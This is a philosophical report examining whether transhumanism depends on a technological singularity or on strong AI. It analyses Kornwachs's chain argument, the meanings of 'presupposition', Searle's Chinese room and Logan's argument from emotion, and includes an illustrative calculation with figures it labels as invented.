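# Does Transhumanism Presuppose a Technological Singularity, and Does It Need Strong AI?

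## The question and the chapter that posed it

Transhumanism is the view that it is possible and desirable to improve the human condition fundamentally through science and technology. Its supporters envision much longer lives, sharper minds and better health, and perhaps eventually beings so altered that the word "human" no longer fits them. People often link transhumanism to the singularity, a supposed break in history caused by greater-than-human intelligence or very fast technical change. They also link it to strong AI, the thesis that running the right program is enough to have a mind that understands rather than only imitates understanding. Some connect the three in what this report calls the chain argument, which holds that strong AI and continuing progress lead to a singularity, and that the singularity leads to transhumanism. The question is whether transhumanism depends on the other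 two. If it does, anyone who doubts that a computer could understand anything has a reason to dismiss the whole project.

Most of transhumanism presupposes neither a technological singularity nor strong AI. A person can want longer lives and better memories, and pursue them through drugs, genetics and implants, without expecting a singularity or having any opinion about whether computers have minds. The exception is a version in which self-improving machines surpass the human species, which involves a singularity by definition. Whether that version also needs strong AI depends on whether the machines must understand what they do or only do it well enough.

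### What transhumanism is and where it came from

The definition above follows Max More, a British-born philosopher who did much to shape the present movement. In *H+: True Transhumanism*, an essay for Metanexus, he describes transhumanism as both a reason-based philosophy and a cultural movement that affirms "the possibility and ..." through science and technology. He says transhumanists want the evolution of intelligent life to continue and accelerate beyond its present human form and limits. This definition includes neither AI nor a singularity, but the phrase "intelligent life" is broader than "human beings" and leaves room for successors who were never human.

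In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More grants that the outlook rests on very general expectations of continued technological advance, but holds that no specific prediction is essential to it. He reports that some transhumanists expect a singularity, while others expect technology to move at different speeds in different fields, with slow periods as well as fast ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) likewise holds, in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, that transhumanism does not depend on superintelligent machines being feasible.

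The word "transhumanism" is older than the movement. Ingrid Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, traces it to a private note of 11 February 1951, in which the British evolutionary biologist Julian Huxley sought a name for "the religion of the future". Huxley used it publicly that April, in lectures in Washington, and brought it to a wide audience in a 1957 essay. Many histories, including Bostrom's, give 1927 instead, probably because Huxley published a revised edition of a 1927 book in 1957. The French engineer Jean Coutrot had written of *transhumanisme* in 1937, but he meant a common ideology that would bridge different groups of people, with no change in human nature. Huxley, a long-standing advocate of eugenics, wanted humanity to take charge of its own evolution. He speculated freely about future technology in other writings, but the first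 well-known version of transhumanism did not involve thinking machines. Abou Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, points out that the 1957 essay leaves future technology aside and dwells on the inner life and "techniques of spiritual development".

The present movement grew up largely apart from Huxley, and mostly in the United States. In the 1960s the physics teacher Robert Ettinger launched cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine will revive them. The Iranian-American writer Fereidoun Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, taught courses on the future in New York and published *Are You a Transhuman?* in 1989. He defined a transhuman as a "transitional human", someone whose values, way of living and use of technology marked a step towards a posthuman era. Bostrom notes that FM-2030 never explained why a nose job and frequent air travel should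 bring anyone closer to posthumanity. In 1988 More and Tom Bell, who wrote under the name Morrow, started the magazine *Extropy*. Their circle, the Extropians, used "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, meaning a system's intelligence, vitality and drive to improve. In a 1990 essay More gave "transhumanism" its modern sense, which he says he arrived at independently.

Bostrom and fellow philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (later renamed Humanity+) in early 1998. They wanted to give transhumanists of all political views a more academically respectable organisation than the movement had had before. The mission statement in Bostrom's *Announcement* (1998) commits the association to promoting research and debate, and to telling the public about the benefits and risks of technologies for overcoming biological limits. It doesn't mention AI or a singularity.

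### Kornwachs's five steps and three versions

Klaus Kornwachs, of the University of Ulm, set out the chain argument in order to criticise it in *Transhumanism as a Derailed Anthropology* (2021), a chapter in Wolfgang Hofkirchner and Hans-Jörg Kreowski's Springer collection *Transhumanism: The Proper Guide to a Posthuman Condition or a Dangerous Idea?* He approaches the subject through philosophical anthropology, the study of what a human being is, and thinks transhumanists start from a bad answer to that question. As he describes their view, one concept of the machine would cover people, animals and computers. He replies that whoever believes in such a concept has to produce it, and that to his knowledge nobody has.

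Early in the chapter he describes an old idea about robots. Once they have clear boundaries between themselves and their surroundings, and can copy and improve themselves, they start a new evolution of their own. From there the story runs through five steps:

- A: robots coexist with the human race.
- B: the human race and the robot race merge, producing cyborgs.
- C: robots become superior to mankind.
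- D: the two come into conflict, with slavery as a possible result.
- E: the human race dies out.

Kornwachs reports that novelists, scientists and philosophers have all discussed such steps, but he does not forecast them himself. He complains that the discussion has left out what people would gain from any of them.

Kornwachs then distinguishes three types of transhumanism and matches them to the steps. In the extropian version, which he assigns to step B, enhancement technology, genetic engineering and better living conditions speed up human evolution towards a superior human being. The improvements, a list he borrows from More, include intelligence, longevity, vitality and capacity for growth.

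In the singularity version, superintelligent machines built by humans act on their own, reproduce, improve themselves and come to rule the earth and space, because they surpass people in every human property. This is step C, and steps D and E may follow. When Kornwachs introduces the three types, he calls the singularity a presupposition only for this version.

In the noosphere version, communication connects people more and more densely until individuals function like cells in a body and a new organism emerges, possibly with its own consciousness and intentions. Kornwachs calls this the evolutionary end of human individuals. The best-known form of this version comes from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, who identified the final merging with the rule of Christ and called it the Omega Point. The Russian scientist Vladimir Vernadsky had already proposed a noosphere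 based purely on natural science, as a third stage after lifeless matter and life. Kornwachs places the variants of the noosphere version at least at step C.

About ten pages later he returns to the three versions and asks which of them need strong AI.

| Version | What happens | Steps | Does it need strong AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extropian | Medicine, genetics and other enhancement improve living people | B | No |
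| Singularity | Autonomous, self-improving machines surpass the human species | C, possibly D and E | Yes |
| Noosphere | Connected individuals merge into one collective mind | At least C | It may play a role, but need not |

He gives a reason only for the "yes", which is that strong AI, together with a belief in continuous technological progress, will lead to a singularity and from there to transhumanism. It is odd for him to rely on this chain argument, since in the next paragraph he suspects hidden interests behind it. He has also just said that nobody can yet tell whether machines need strong AI to program and control themselves, the level of autonomy he thinks a singularity requires. The "no" for the extropian version is much easier to defend, because living longer or having a better memory doesn't require a computer with a mind.

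The versions match the steps more loosely than the table suggests. All five steps concern robots, but the extropian version can do without them. A person who lives to 150 thanks to gene therapy has not merged with anything. In the Metanexus essay, More says that transhumanists generally look down on the cyborg as a primitive and unhelpful concept. He does look forward to people integrating intelligent technology into themselves, so step B describes part of what the Extropians wanted, but only part. The noosphere version fits the steps even less well, because in it a collective of people becomes superior, and it has no role for the robots of step C.

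The three versions also differ widely in how many transhumanists hold them. Bostrom says that the line of thought running from Teilhard to the physicist Frank Tipler has not caught on among transhumanists. Huxley and Teilhard were friends, and Dunér finds Teilhard using the adjective "trans-humaine" from the late 1930s, so the noosphere is part of transhumanism's history, though it has been marginal in the movement since 1990. Any serious disagreement about what transhumanism depends on therefore concerns the extropian and singularity versions, and people have disagreed for longer about whether those two belong under one name.

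### Transhumanism and technological posthumanism

Oliver Krüger (2021), in *"The Singularity is near!" Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*, argues that they do not. He keeps "transhumanism" for the movement of Ettinger, FM-2030, More and the World Transhumanist Association. For a handful of authors who since the mid-1980s have looked forward to artificial intelligences replacing human beings, he uses "technological posthumanism". (The adjective matters, because scholars in art and cultural studies use "posthumanism" for something else.)

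Krüger names four main proponents. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, described in *Mind Children* (1988) a future in which humanity's "own artificial progeny" has usurped it, and explained in technical detail how a machine might scan a brain and continue the person's life as a simulation. Tipler, a mathematical physicist, expects that billions of years from now the last humans will survive as virtual beings in gigantic computers. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supplied the underlying idea that a human being is a kind of information-processing machine. His former student Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who later joined Google, became the most famous of the four with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which put the singularity in 2045.

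Krüger separates posthumanism from transhumanism by origin and content. The four argued from cybernetics, the theory of control and communication in animals and machines, and did not refer to the transhumanist movement or its themes before the early 2000s. Transhumanists are concerned with smart drugs, diets, prosthetics and cryonics, which posthumanist books rarely mention, and they envision humankind developing. In the posthumanist books, robots and AI carry evolution forward, and human immortality inside a computer is a welcome side effect.

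If Krüger is right, Kornwachs's singularity version is really posthumanism, and the chain argument does not lead to transhumanism. Kornwachs's examples support this reading. He says that the protagonists of singularity and transhumanism are themselves deeply engaged in AI and robotics, and his footnote names Kurzweil, Minsky and Moravec, three of Krüger's four. An earlier article by the philosopher Don Ihde had named the same three and no other transhumanists. More replied in the Metanexus essay that Ihde was attacking views few or no transhumanists hold, and added that Kurzweil "definitely resists the label".

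Russell Blackford, another philosopher, made a similar protest in *H+: Trite Truths About Technology*, also for Metanexus. The theologian Ted Peters had based his account of transhumanism largely on books by Kurzweil and one other author. Blackford, who defends the basic idea of transhumanism but is ambivalent about the name, called Kurzweil one of its "high-profile fellow-travelers" and said that Kurzweil's theories were not generally accepted in the movement. According to Blackford, the essential idea is just that, within certain limits, it is desirable to use emerging technologies to enhance human capacities and make other beneficial changes to human traits.

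More and Blackford were both answering critics, and it suited them to distance themselves from the boldest forecasts. The separation was also never as clean as they or Krüger suggest. Transhumanists were reading the posthumanist authors even while those authors ignored the movement. Dunér notes that More put "singularity" on a list of suitably futuristic words in an early issue of *Extropy*, and that in the 1990s the magazine promised its readers intelligent machines along with longer lives. Kurzweil has co-written books of advice on living long enough to live forever, a typical extropian theme. When More discusses transhumanists who make predictions, "whether or not they apply that term to themselves", Kurzweil is his leading example.

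Farman, an anthropologist, goes further and puts machine intelligence at the centre of transhumanism. He describes its core as the claim that mind reduces to information, so that machines can become conscious and will eventually make biological humans obsolete. He counts Kurzweil among the transhumanists without hesitation. He also mentions a distinction between "carbon-based" and "silicon-based" transhumanism, which, much like Krüger's, separates enhancing bodies from speculating about minds and superintelligence.

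Farman's evidence is mostly about what influential people around the movement have imagined, and he is persuasive about that. More and Blackford describe the least someone must believe to count as a transhumanist, which is what matters when asking what transhumanism presupposes. A view can attract many people who expect a singularity without requiring anyone to expect one. Still, enough transhumanists do expect one that it would be evasive to exclude the singularity version by definition, and calling that version posthumanism would not settle whether its machines need minds.

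## What "presupposition" can mean, and the argument step by step

Whether the machines in the singularity version need minds is a question about dependence, and Kornwachs uses the word "presupposition" for most of his claims about dependence. According to the abstract of his chapter, some proponents treat artificial intelligence as a presupposition for machine autonomy, autonomy and conscious machines as the presupposition for a singularity, and a singularity as a presupposition for transhumanism. But "X is a presupposition of Y" can mean at least four things. The differences matter to someone who doubts strong AI because each meaning has different consequences for Y if X is false.

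### Four senses of the word

"Y presupposes X" can mean that X is a necessary condition for Y, so Y cannot happen or be true without X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of a locked front door that cannot be opened without violence unless you use the key. Anyone who opened it without violence must therefore have used the key. The key may not be enough, though, because the door may also be bolted.

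"Presupposition" can also mean a premise in someone's argument for Y. Suppose a man says the pharmacy will be open because it is Tuesday. If it is Monday, his reason is false, but the pharmacy may still be open. A false premise removes that support for Y, but showing that Y is false takes a further argument.

A presupposition may also be just a background belief that people who hold Y take for granted. Friends planning a picnic by a lake may all assume that the lake road is open, but if it is closed, they will probably still want the picnic and take another road. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker developed a theory of this sense in the 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011), he wanted to study what people presuppose when they speak, rather than what words or sentences presuppose. Roughly, speakers presuppose whatever they expect everyone in the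 conversation to accept already. Some of the evidence that ties transhumanism to the singularity concerns beliefs of this kind. For example, Krüger described a change in what people expected when he observed in 2021 that the singularity had become increasingly important to transhumanist visions over the previous 20 years.

Philosophers of language also use "presupposition" in a more technical sense. In 1950 P. F. Strawson considered the sentence "The king of France is wise" when France has no king. Bertrand Russell's theory makes the sentence false, because part of what it states is that there is a king of France. According to Cohen (2008), in *Strawson*, Russell holds that the sentence cannot be true unless there is a king, while Strawson holds that it cannot be true or false unless there is one. The idea goes back to Gottlob Frege in 1892, and Rumfitt (1998), in *Presupposition*, illustrates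 it with "Kepler died in misery", which has no truth value unless there was such a person as Kepler. Similarly, if you told someone who has no brother, "Your brother's car is blocking the drive," neither "yes, it is" nor "no, it isn't" would be a good answer.

The standard test for this sense is negation. Someone who says "The king of France is wise" and someone who says "The king of France is not wise" both take for granted that France has a king, so the presupposition survives denial. Cohen thinks Strawson's theory has a serious weakness because it has to explain how a meaningful sentence can be neither true nor false, but the test is still useful here. Transhumanists affirm that it is possible and desirable to improve the human condition fundamentally by technology, and their opponents deny it. Neither side has to take a singularity for granted, so transhumanism does not presuppose one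 in Strawson's sense.

The singularity version does not presuppose a singularity in this sense either. It predicts that self-improving machines will surpass the human species, and if they never do, the prediction is simply false. Talk of "the singularity" as something on its way does presuppose one, as in Kurzweil's title *The Singularity Is Near*. A reader who replies that it is still far off has already accepted that it is coming.

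The technical sense of "presupposition" is easy to confuse with a plain necessary condition. *Presuppositions and the Content Implication* (Łukowski, Olszewski and Rudnicki, 2025) correctly describes Strawson's presuppositions as "necessary preconditions for the truth of other sentences". But Russell would also have agreed that "The king of France is bald" can be true only if France has a king. Strawson's distinctive claim is that France must have a king even for the sentence to be false.

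Kornwachs is German, and the word behind his "presupposition" is probably *Voraussetzung*, which has a broader meaning than the English term. Langenscheidt's German–English dictionary lists "assumption", "premise" and "presupposition" as translations, but also "prerequisite", "precondition" and "requirement". Its examples include basing an argument on false premises (*von falschen Voraussetzungen*) and an agreement made on a tacit understanding (*unter der stillschweigenden Voraussetzung*). The everyday German word therefore covers necessary conditions, premises and background beliefs, and Frege also used it for the technical sense.

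Kornwachs uses "presupposition" just as broadly in English. He calls weak AI, the more modest claim that machines can simulate mental abilities, a "necessary but not sufficient presupposition" for autonomous systems, by which he plainly means a condition. A page later, he calls AI development a presupposition of singularity and, in the same sentence, asks the reader to presuppose that a singularity will free people from disease and hard work. The verb "presuppose" here just means "assume for the sake of argument".

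### The chain argument in letters

Let A stand for the strong AI thesis, P for continuing technological progress, S for a singularity, and T for the outcome transhumanists hope for, a fundamental transformation of the human condition by technology. The chain argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If A and P, then S.
2. If S, then T.
3. A and P.
4. Therefore, T.

The argument is valid, meaning that anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion. It needs both A and P. Strong AI is a thesis about what it takes to have a mind, and if it is true, it was already true in 1850, when nobody had a computer. The argument therefore also needs progress to supply the machines.

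Kornwachs draws a different conclusion from the first two premises. He writes that the singularity version "needs strong AI, since" the chain leads from strong AI to transhumanism. But "T needs A" means "if T, then A", which does not follow from the premises. Together, the first two give "if A and P, then T", which makes A part of a sufficient condition for T but does not show that A is necessary.

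On the standard account in logic textbooks, if one thing is sufficient for another, the second is necessary for the first, so the two premises make T a necessary condition of A and P together. If the transhumanist outcome never arrives, then either strong AI is false or progress has stopped. That inference is legitimate, but it is odd to call T a condition here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which Audrey's friends will celebrate if she wins the race. If they don't celebrate, one can infer that she lost, but nobody would say that her victory depended on the celebration. A sceptic about strong AI would need to infer "not T" from "not A", and the premises don't support that inference, just as Audrey's losing wouldn't show that her friends didn't celebrate.

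One possible case shows the gap. Suppose no computer ever understands anything and no singularity ever happens, but medicine keeps improving. By 2150, gene therapy and new drugs let people live in good health to 200, with far better memories than anyone has today. In this case A and S are false, while P and T are true. Both premises still hold, because the first only describes what happens if A and P are both true, and the second only describes what happens if there is a singularity. So T can be true without A even when both premises are true.

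Kornwachs could fairly answer that he says "needs" only of the singularity version, and that people who live to 200 belong to the extropian one. But his argument has the same gap for the singularity version. Suppose machines design better machines, which design still better ones, until they surpass people at everything people do, but none of them understands anything. This may be impossible, but the first two premises don't rule it out. To rule it out, Kornwachs would have to show that machines need understanding to get that far, and his "since" clause gives no reason to think they do.

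A might be what the philosopher J. L. Mackie called an INUS condition. He argued that causes are at least INUS conditions, meaning "Insufficient but Necessary parts of a condition which is itself Unnecessary but Sufficient". For example, a cigarette end can start a forest fire in a drought. The cigarette would not be enough in wet weather. It is enough when combined with the drought, but lightning could start a fire too. Epidemiologists use a similar model for the causes of disease.

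Calling A an INUS condition of the transhumanist outcome would be a much weaker claim than saying that the outcome needs A, but the chain argument doesn't establish even that. For A to be a necessary part of the package, progress alone must not be enough, and the first premise allows that progress could produce a singularity without strong AI.

Kornwachs's wording allows a more charitable reading. He speaks of the "epistemic claim" of strong AI and of "belief" in progress. A claim or a belief cannot produce the technology, but it can lead a person to expect a singularity and then to embrace transhumanism. If that is what he means, strong AI is a premise or a background belief of the people he criticises, and he may well be right that many of them reason this way. Refuting strong AI would then remove one of their arguments without showing that their conclusion is false.

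### A version that works

To show that the singularity version needs strong AI, each step has to run from the thing that depends to the thing it depends on. Let M stand for the future the singularity version describes, in which autonomous, self-improving machines surpass the human species, and let O stand for out-of-the-loop autonomy. The repaired argument is:

1. If M, then S.
2. If S, then O.
3. If O, then A.
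4. Therefore, if M, then A.

This argument is also valid, and its conclusion is the one Kornwachs wants. It is close to his abstract, where each item presupposes the one before it. The abstract and the "since" sentence therefore state the chain in opposite directions. Someone could believe both but would need a separate argument for each, just as showing that a key is needed to open a door does not show that the key is enough.

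The first step is true by definition, because the singularity version has a singularity in it. The second depends on what autonomy means. Kornwachs borrows three stages of autonomy from the debate about autonomous weapons. In the lowest, people program, operate and control the device. In the middle stage, people still program and control it, but it runs automatically and takes over some decisions. In the highest, called out-of-the-loop autonomy, a system programs and controls itself, although its most general goals are still implicitly programmed. Kornwachs thinks a singularity would require something comparable to this highest stage. That is reasonable if a singularity means machines that improve themselves beyond human control, but doubtful if the term covers any period of very fast technical change, since people could stay in charge of the machines throughout.

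The argument depends mainly on the third step, which Kornwachs leaves open. He says that strong AI "could be" a presupposition for out-of-the-loop autonomy, so by his own account the singularity version only "perhaps" needs strong AI.

He might try to avoid the third step by defining a singularity so that it requires minds. He describes a singularity as the development of systems that surpass the human abilities listed in his table comparing people, animals and machines. These include self-consciousness, free will, love, forgiveness and humour, as well as pattern recognition and information processing. If machines must exceed people in all of these, a singularity requires conscious machines by definition, and he doesn't need to show what autonomy requires.

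But this definition makes the conclusion true by stipulation, and it changes what "singularity" means. If unconscious machines outthought everyone and took control of the planet, that would not count as a singularity, although it is a large part of what people who use the word hope for or fear. The definition would not quite establish A either, since a machine might be conscious because of what it is made of and not because of its program.

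The repaired argument no longer includes progress. We can easily add it back, since a singularity presumably also requires continuing progress, but it then becomes a second necessary condition alongside A. A critic could attack the singularity version by disputing either condition.

### The same chain in reverse

If M requires S, S requires O, and O requires A, then O, S and M are all false if A is false. Several critics of the singularity argue this way, though they may go directly from minds to the singularity without mentioning autonomy. Robert Logan, a physicist at the University of Toronto, states the necessary condition in the title of his paper, *Can Computers Become Conscious, an Essential Condition for the Singularity?* (Logan, 2017), and devotes a section to why a computer cannot be conscious. He appeals to the role of emotion in reasoning and objects that AI takes no account of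 work or biology.

Kornwachs cites this article in his abstract for a view he attributes to "some proponents". But Logan is not a proponent of the singularity. He and Adriana Braga wrote a chapter called *The Singularity Hoax* in the same collection as Kornwachs's chapter. So people on opposite sides can accept the claim that a singularity requires conscious machines. An enthusiast who thinks machines will be conscious can then expect a singularity if the other conditions hold, while a critic who thinks machines cannot be conscious has to reject one.

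That shared claim is the weakest part of the critics' argument. Logan quotes a distinction between phenomenal consciousness, the experience of what it is like to be in a state, and access consciousness, which makes information available for reasoning and guiding action. A machine that redesigns itself would surely need something like access consciousness, but it is much less clear why it would need experience. Showing that computers feel nothing is therefore not enough to prove that they cannot improve themselves.

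Even if the critics were completely right, they would refute only the singularity version. IAI's *The false religion of transhumanism*, an essay hostile to the whole movement, accuses transhumanists of pretending that "simulation is instantiation", or treating an imitation of a thing as the thing itself. It summarizes their aims as to "copy life, edit humanity, and delete death". The complaint about simulation is a serious objection to copying life, at least if the copies are supposed to be minds running on computers. It doesn't apply to attempts to edit humanity with genetics or postpone death with medicine. There may be good objections to those projects, but critics have to make them separately.

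Kornwachs reports that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said in a talk at the University of Stuttgart that it was a logical contradiction to warn of the dangers of future AI while holding that AI's aims are impossible in principle. Kornwachs comes close to doing both, since he lists several limits of computers and then urges readers to "resist the beginnings". Simon's charge would be fair if the danger required strong AI. But if out-of-the-loop autonomy is possible without a mind, a critic can deny that machines will ever understand anything and still fear what they will do. A critic who wants to hold both views therefore has a reason to reject the third step of the repaired argument. Without that step, refuting strong AI no longer refutes the singularity version.

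### Forecasts and value judgements

So far T and M have stood for things that may or may not happen. This suits Kornwachs, who describes transhumanism as making forecasts in the form of promises and ends by calling the discussion about the singularity and transhumanism a matter of forecasts "or better, prophecy". Max More's definition is instead about possibility and desirability, as is the account by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) in *Aspects of Mind Uploading*, another chapter in the collection. Häggström says transhumanists claim that developing into posthuman forms of life is "not only possible but desirable". Neither account includes a prediction that it will happen.

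The difference matters because a forecast can depend on something that the value judgement does not. A doctor in 1900 could want a cure for tuberculosis without knowing whether one would ever come, and a cure was worth wanting before any of the discoveries it required. Similarly, strong AI might be necessary for some transhumanist prediction to come true and still be irrelevant to whether the predicted future would be good.

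People can also accept the forecast and reject the value judgement. Häggström calls the opponents of transhumanism bioconservatives, and says they hold that such changes are undesirable or even forbidden. A bioconservative may be sure that posthuman beings are coming and regard this as a disaster, so believing the forecast is not enough to make someone a transhumanist.

Facts about technology could refute only one part of More's definition, the claim that technical means could fundamentally improve the human condition. This claim is true if even one such means works, and Häggström mentions drugs, genetics and direct connections between brains and computers. The failure of strong AI would not obviously rule out any of them.

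Strong AI could still matter to the value judgement in a different way. Someone might welcome machines as humanity's successors only if those machines had minds. That person would want the singularity version only if A held, whether or not the machines' success depended on A.

### An example with invented figures

Numbers make it easier to see how much a refutation of strong AI would change. The figures here are invented, and their only purpose is to show how the parts fit together. Suppose somebody gives the strong AI thesis a 0.6 chance of being true and continuing progress a 0.8 chance, and treats the two as independent. If both hold, the chance of a singularity is 0.5. If there is a singularity, the chance that it brings about the transhumanist outcome is also 0.5. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is

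0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.12.

No single step looks unlikely, but the whole chain has a probability of only about 0.12. If the chain were the only way to reach T, refuting A would lower the probability of T to zero.

Now suppose there are other routes, such as medicine and genetics, and that T has a 0.25 chance whenever the chain fails. The chain fails with a chance of 0.88, so the total is

0.12 + 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.34.

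If A turns out to be false, the chain contributes nothing and the chance of T falls to 0.25. If A turns out to be true, the chain's chance rises to 0.20 and the chance of T to 0.40.

| | A has a chance of 0.6 | A is false | A is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chain is the only route to T | 0.12 | 0 | 0.20 |
| T has a 0.25 chance if the chain fails | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

With these figures and other routes open, settling the dispute about strong AI would change the chance of the transhumanist outcome by less than 0.1, from 0.34 to either 0.25 or 0.40. If strong AI were refuted, the remaining chance would depend entirely on the other routes, and the chain argument contains no information about those. The claim that T needs A means that the other routes have no chance when A is false.

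The same calculation works for the singularity. With the original figures, the chance of a singularity through strong AI and progress is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.24. Suppose there is also a 0.1 chance of one if strong AI is false but progress continues. That adds 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.032, for a total of about 0.27. Refuting A would then cut the chance of a singularity to 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. It would fall to zero only for someone who set the 0.1 to zero, ruling out that a machine without a mind could program and control itself.

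## Strong AI: a theory of mind or a level of ability

Some writers use "strong AI" to mean a theory of what a mind is, and others use it to mean a level of ability. Using one term for both makes it easy to assume that a machine would need a mind to run its own development.

### Three definitions

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) distinguished strong from weak AI in order to attack the strong version. Strong AI, as he defined it, is the claim that a rightly programmed computer "really is a mind" and that its program also explains how people understand things. Weak AI, to which he did not object, is the claim that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, for instance because they let researchers state and test hypotheses more precisely. Both terms name claims about programs, so strong AI in his sense is not something anyone could build.

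Kornwachs defines strong AI as the view that algorithms can generate human cognitive processes, including higher abilities such as doubt, judgement and self-awareness. Weak AI is the view that algorithms can only simulate these processes, more or less perfectly. He has ordinary computers in mind but also allows for future machines that combine digital circuits with biological tissue, which makes his definition looser than Searle's. If a machine built partly from living neurons understood Chinese, Searle could agree that it did, but he would attribute the understanding to the neurons rather than the program.

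Kurzweil uses "strong AI" for a level of ability. In a *Forbes* essay quoted in Mike Treder's *Advanced Human Intelligence* (2005), he describes it as "machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence" and contrasts it with "narrow" AI, which equals or exceeds people at specific tasks such as landing aircraft. In The Kurzweil Library's excerpt, *Long Live AI* (2005), he estimated that about 10 quadrillion calculations a second would provide "a functional equivalent" of all the regions of the brain. He expected that much computing power to cost $1,000 by around 2020, which left the algorithms as the main point of controversy. His definition does not require the machine to understand what it does. A less confusing name is human-level AI, meaning a machine that matches people across intellectual tasks, whether or not it understands or feels anything.

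Reference works distinguish the two notions. Müller (2020) notes in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that people usually distinguish "artificial general intelligence", a common name for human-level AI, from Searle's strong AI. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* separates the question of whether machines can think at all from whether they can approach or surpass the human level.

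Suppose a town asks a machine to design a footbridge. The machine notices that the river survey contradicts the flood records, writes to the surveyor about it, and produces a cheaper and safer design than three engineering firms do. It does equally well at tax law, chemistry and every other intellectual task it is given. By Kurzweil's definition, this is strong AI. If Searle is right, however, the program does not make the machine understand what a river is or that anyone could drown in one, though this does not affect whether the bridge will hold. Conversely, a program that really understood fifty words, as a small child does, would support strong AI in Searle's sense but could not design the bridge.

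### The Chinese room

Searle's argument started from a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Schank's program could infer that a man like this had not eaten the hamburger, which the story leaves out. Supporters of strong AI said the machine understood the story.

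Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He follows the rules to match symbols by shape alone and hands some of them back. To the people outside, one batch is a story, another is a set of questions, and the symbols he hands back are answers. Eventually nobody can tell his answers from those of a native speaker, yet he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He has done everything a computer does when it runs the program. He concludes that if running the program doesn't make him understand Chinese, it doesn't make a computer understand it either.

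One reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, is that the man is only part of a system that includes the rules and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. But suppose the man says in English that he doesn't like hamburgers, and when asked in Chinese, writes symbols that mean he loves them. Some process in his head is producing opinions that he doesn't share and can't read. His own ignorance of Chinese doesn't obviously show that the process lacks understanding. Searle insists that the process would know only which squiggle follows which, but his opponents deny this.

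Others argued that if the computer controlled a robot with a camera and limbs, its symbols would be connected to the things they stand for. Searle replies that some of the symbols reaching him in the room might come from a camera, and some of those he sends out might move a robot's legs, without his knowing it. A third group proposed a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle then replaces the symbols with a huge arrangement of water pipes, in which the man opens and closes valves that correspond to the brain's synapses. He finds it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. Many readers share that intuition, but it may only show that people find it hard to picture understanding in water pipes, and it is about as hard to picture in brain tissue.

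In a passage that Amara Angelica (2001) posted to a mailing list, Kurzweil similarly argued that Searle's reasoning, if it worked, would also show that the human brain has no understanding, because no single neuron understands English. Searle can answer that his argument is about programs, and that a brain does more than run one. He thinks brains produce understanding through their particular biology, much as plants carry out photosynthesis through theirs. He does not know which features of the brain do this, and he thinks only research could show whether some other chemistry could also produce understanding.

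The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* distinguishes two conclusions. The narrow one is that programming a computer may make it appear to understand language but doesn't produce real understanding. This is enough to refute the strong AI thesis. The broader conclusion is that human minds are not computational systems.

Neither conclusion limits what a computer can do. Searle assumes that the room's answers are perfect, because the argument would prove little if they were bad. He also grants that machines can think, because people "are precisely such machines". A reader could accept the argument and still expect human-level AI within a year.

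### Logan's argument from emotion

Critics who want to rule out a singularity therefore have to show that a machine without a mind would also fall short in what it can do, which the Chinese room doesn't show. Logan tries to show this with a theory of where human thought comes from. In his account, making tools, controlling fire and hunting in groups made early humans' lives too complicated to manage by perception alone, and speech and concepts then emerged together. The word "water" brought together all of people's experiences of water, including drinking it, bathing in it and standing in the rain, and a computer that processes the word has had none of them.

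Logan then draws on Darwin's view that emotional expressions evolved because they were useful, and on work by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, for whom emotion is "always in the loop of reason". On this view, emotion helps to keep the body in balance and is critical to learning and memory. Logan also cites his own earlier work on the physical basis of information, according to which making information takes work, and it is living things that do it.

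Together these points suggest an argument that there will be no singularity. People need emotion to reason well, emotion belongs to a living body that has to keep itself going, and a computer has no such body, so it can't be conscious or reason as people do.

The first step may well be true of people, but the argument is weak where it moves from how people reason to how anything would have to reason. A parent who dips an elbow into a baby's bath judges the heat by feeling it, but a thermometer measures it more accurately without feeling anything. If good reasoning requires emotion, machines that lack emotion should reason badly, and their work should show it. If their work is as good as a person's, either something else in them does what emotion does for people, or good reasoning doesn't require emotion.

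In *AI and the Singularity*, a collection of papers by supporters and sceptics, Logan and Adriana Braga (2020) object that believers in the singularity reduce intelligence to logic and computation. They argue that human intelligence also includes qualities that machines lack: "curiosity, imagination, intuition, emotions, passion, desires, pleasure, aesthetics, joy", as well as purpose, objectives, goals, telos (an ultimate aim), values, morality, experience, wisdom, judgement and humour. Kornwachs borrows from this list in his account of what distinguishes people from animals and machines.

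The list mixes abilities with feelings. Judgement is partly an ability, which an employer can check by looking at someone's decisions. Joy is a feeling, and an engineer may design excellent processors without it. Goals are harder to classify. A machine that improves itself must at least act as if it had a goal, but a route planner already does that when it looks for the quickest route. Logan and Braga would have to show that self-improvement needs goals in some richer sense.

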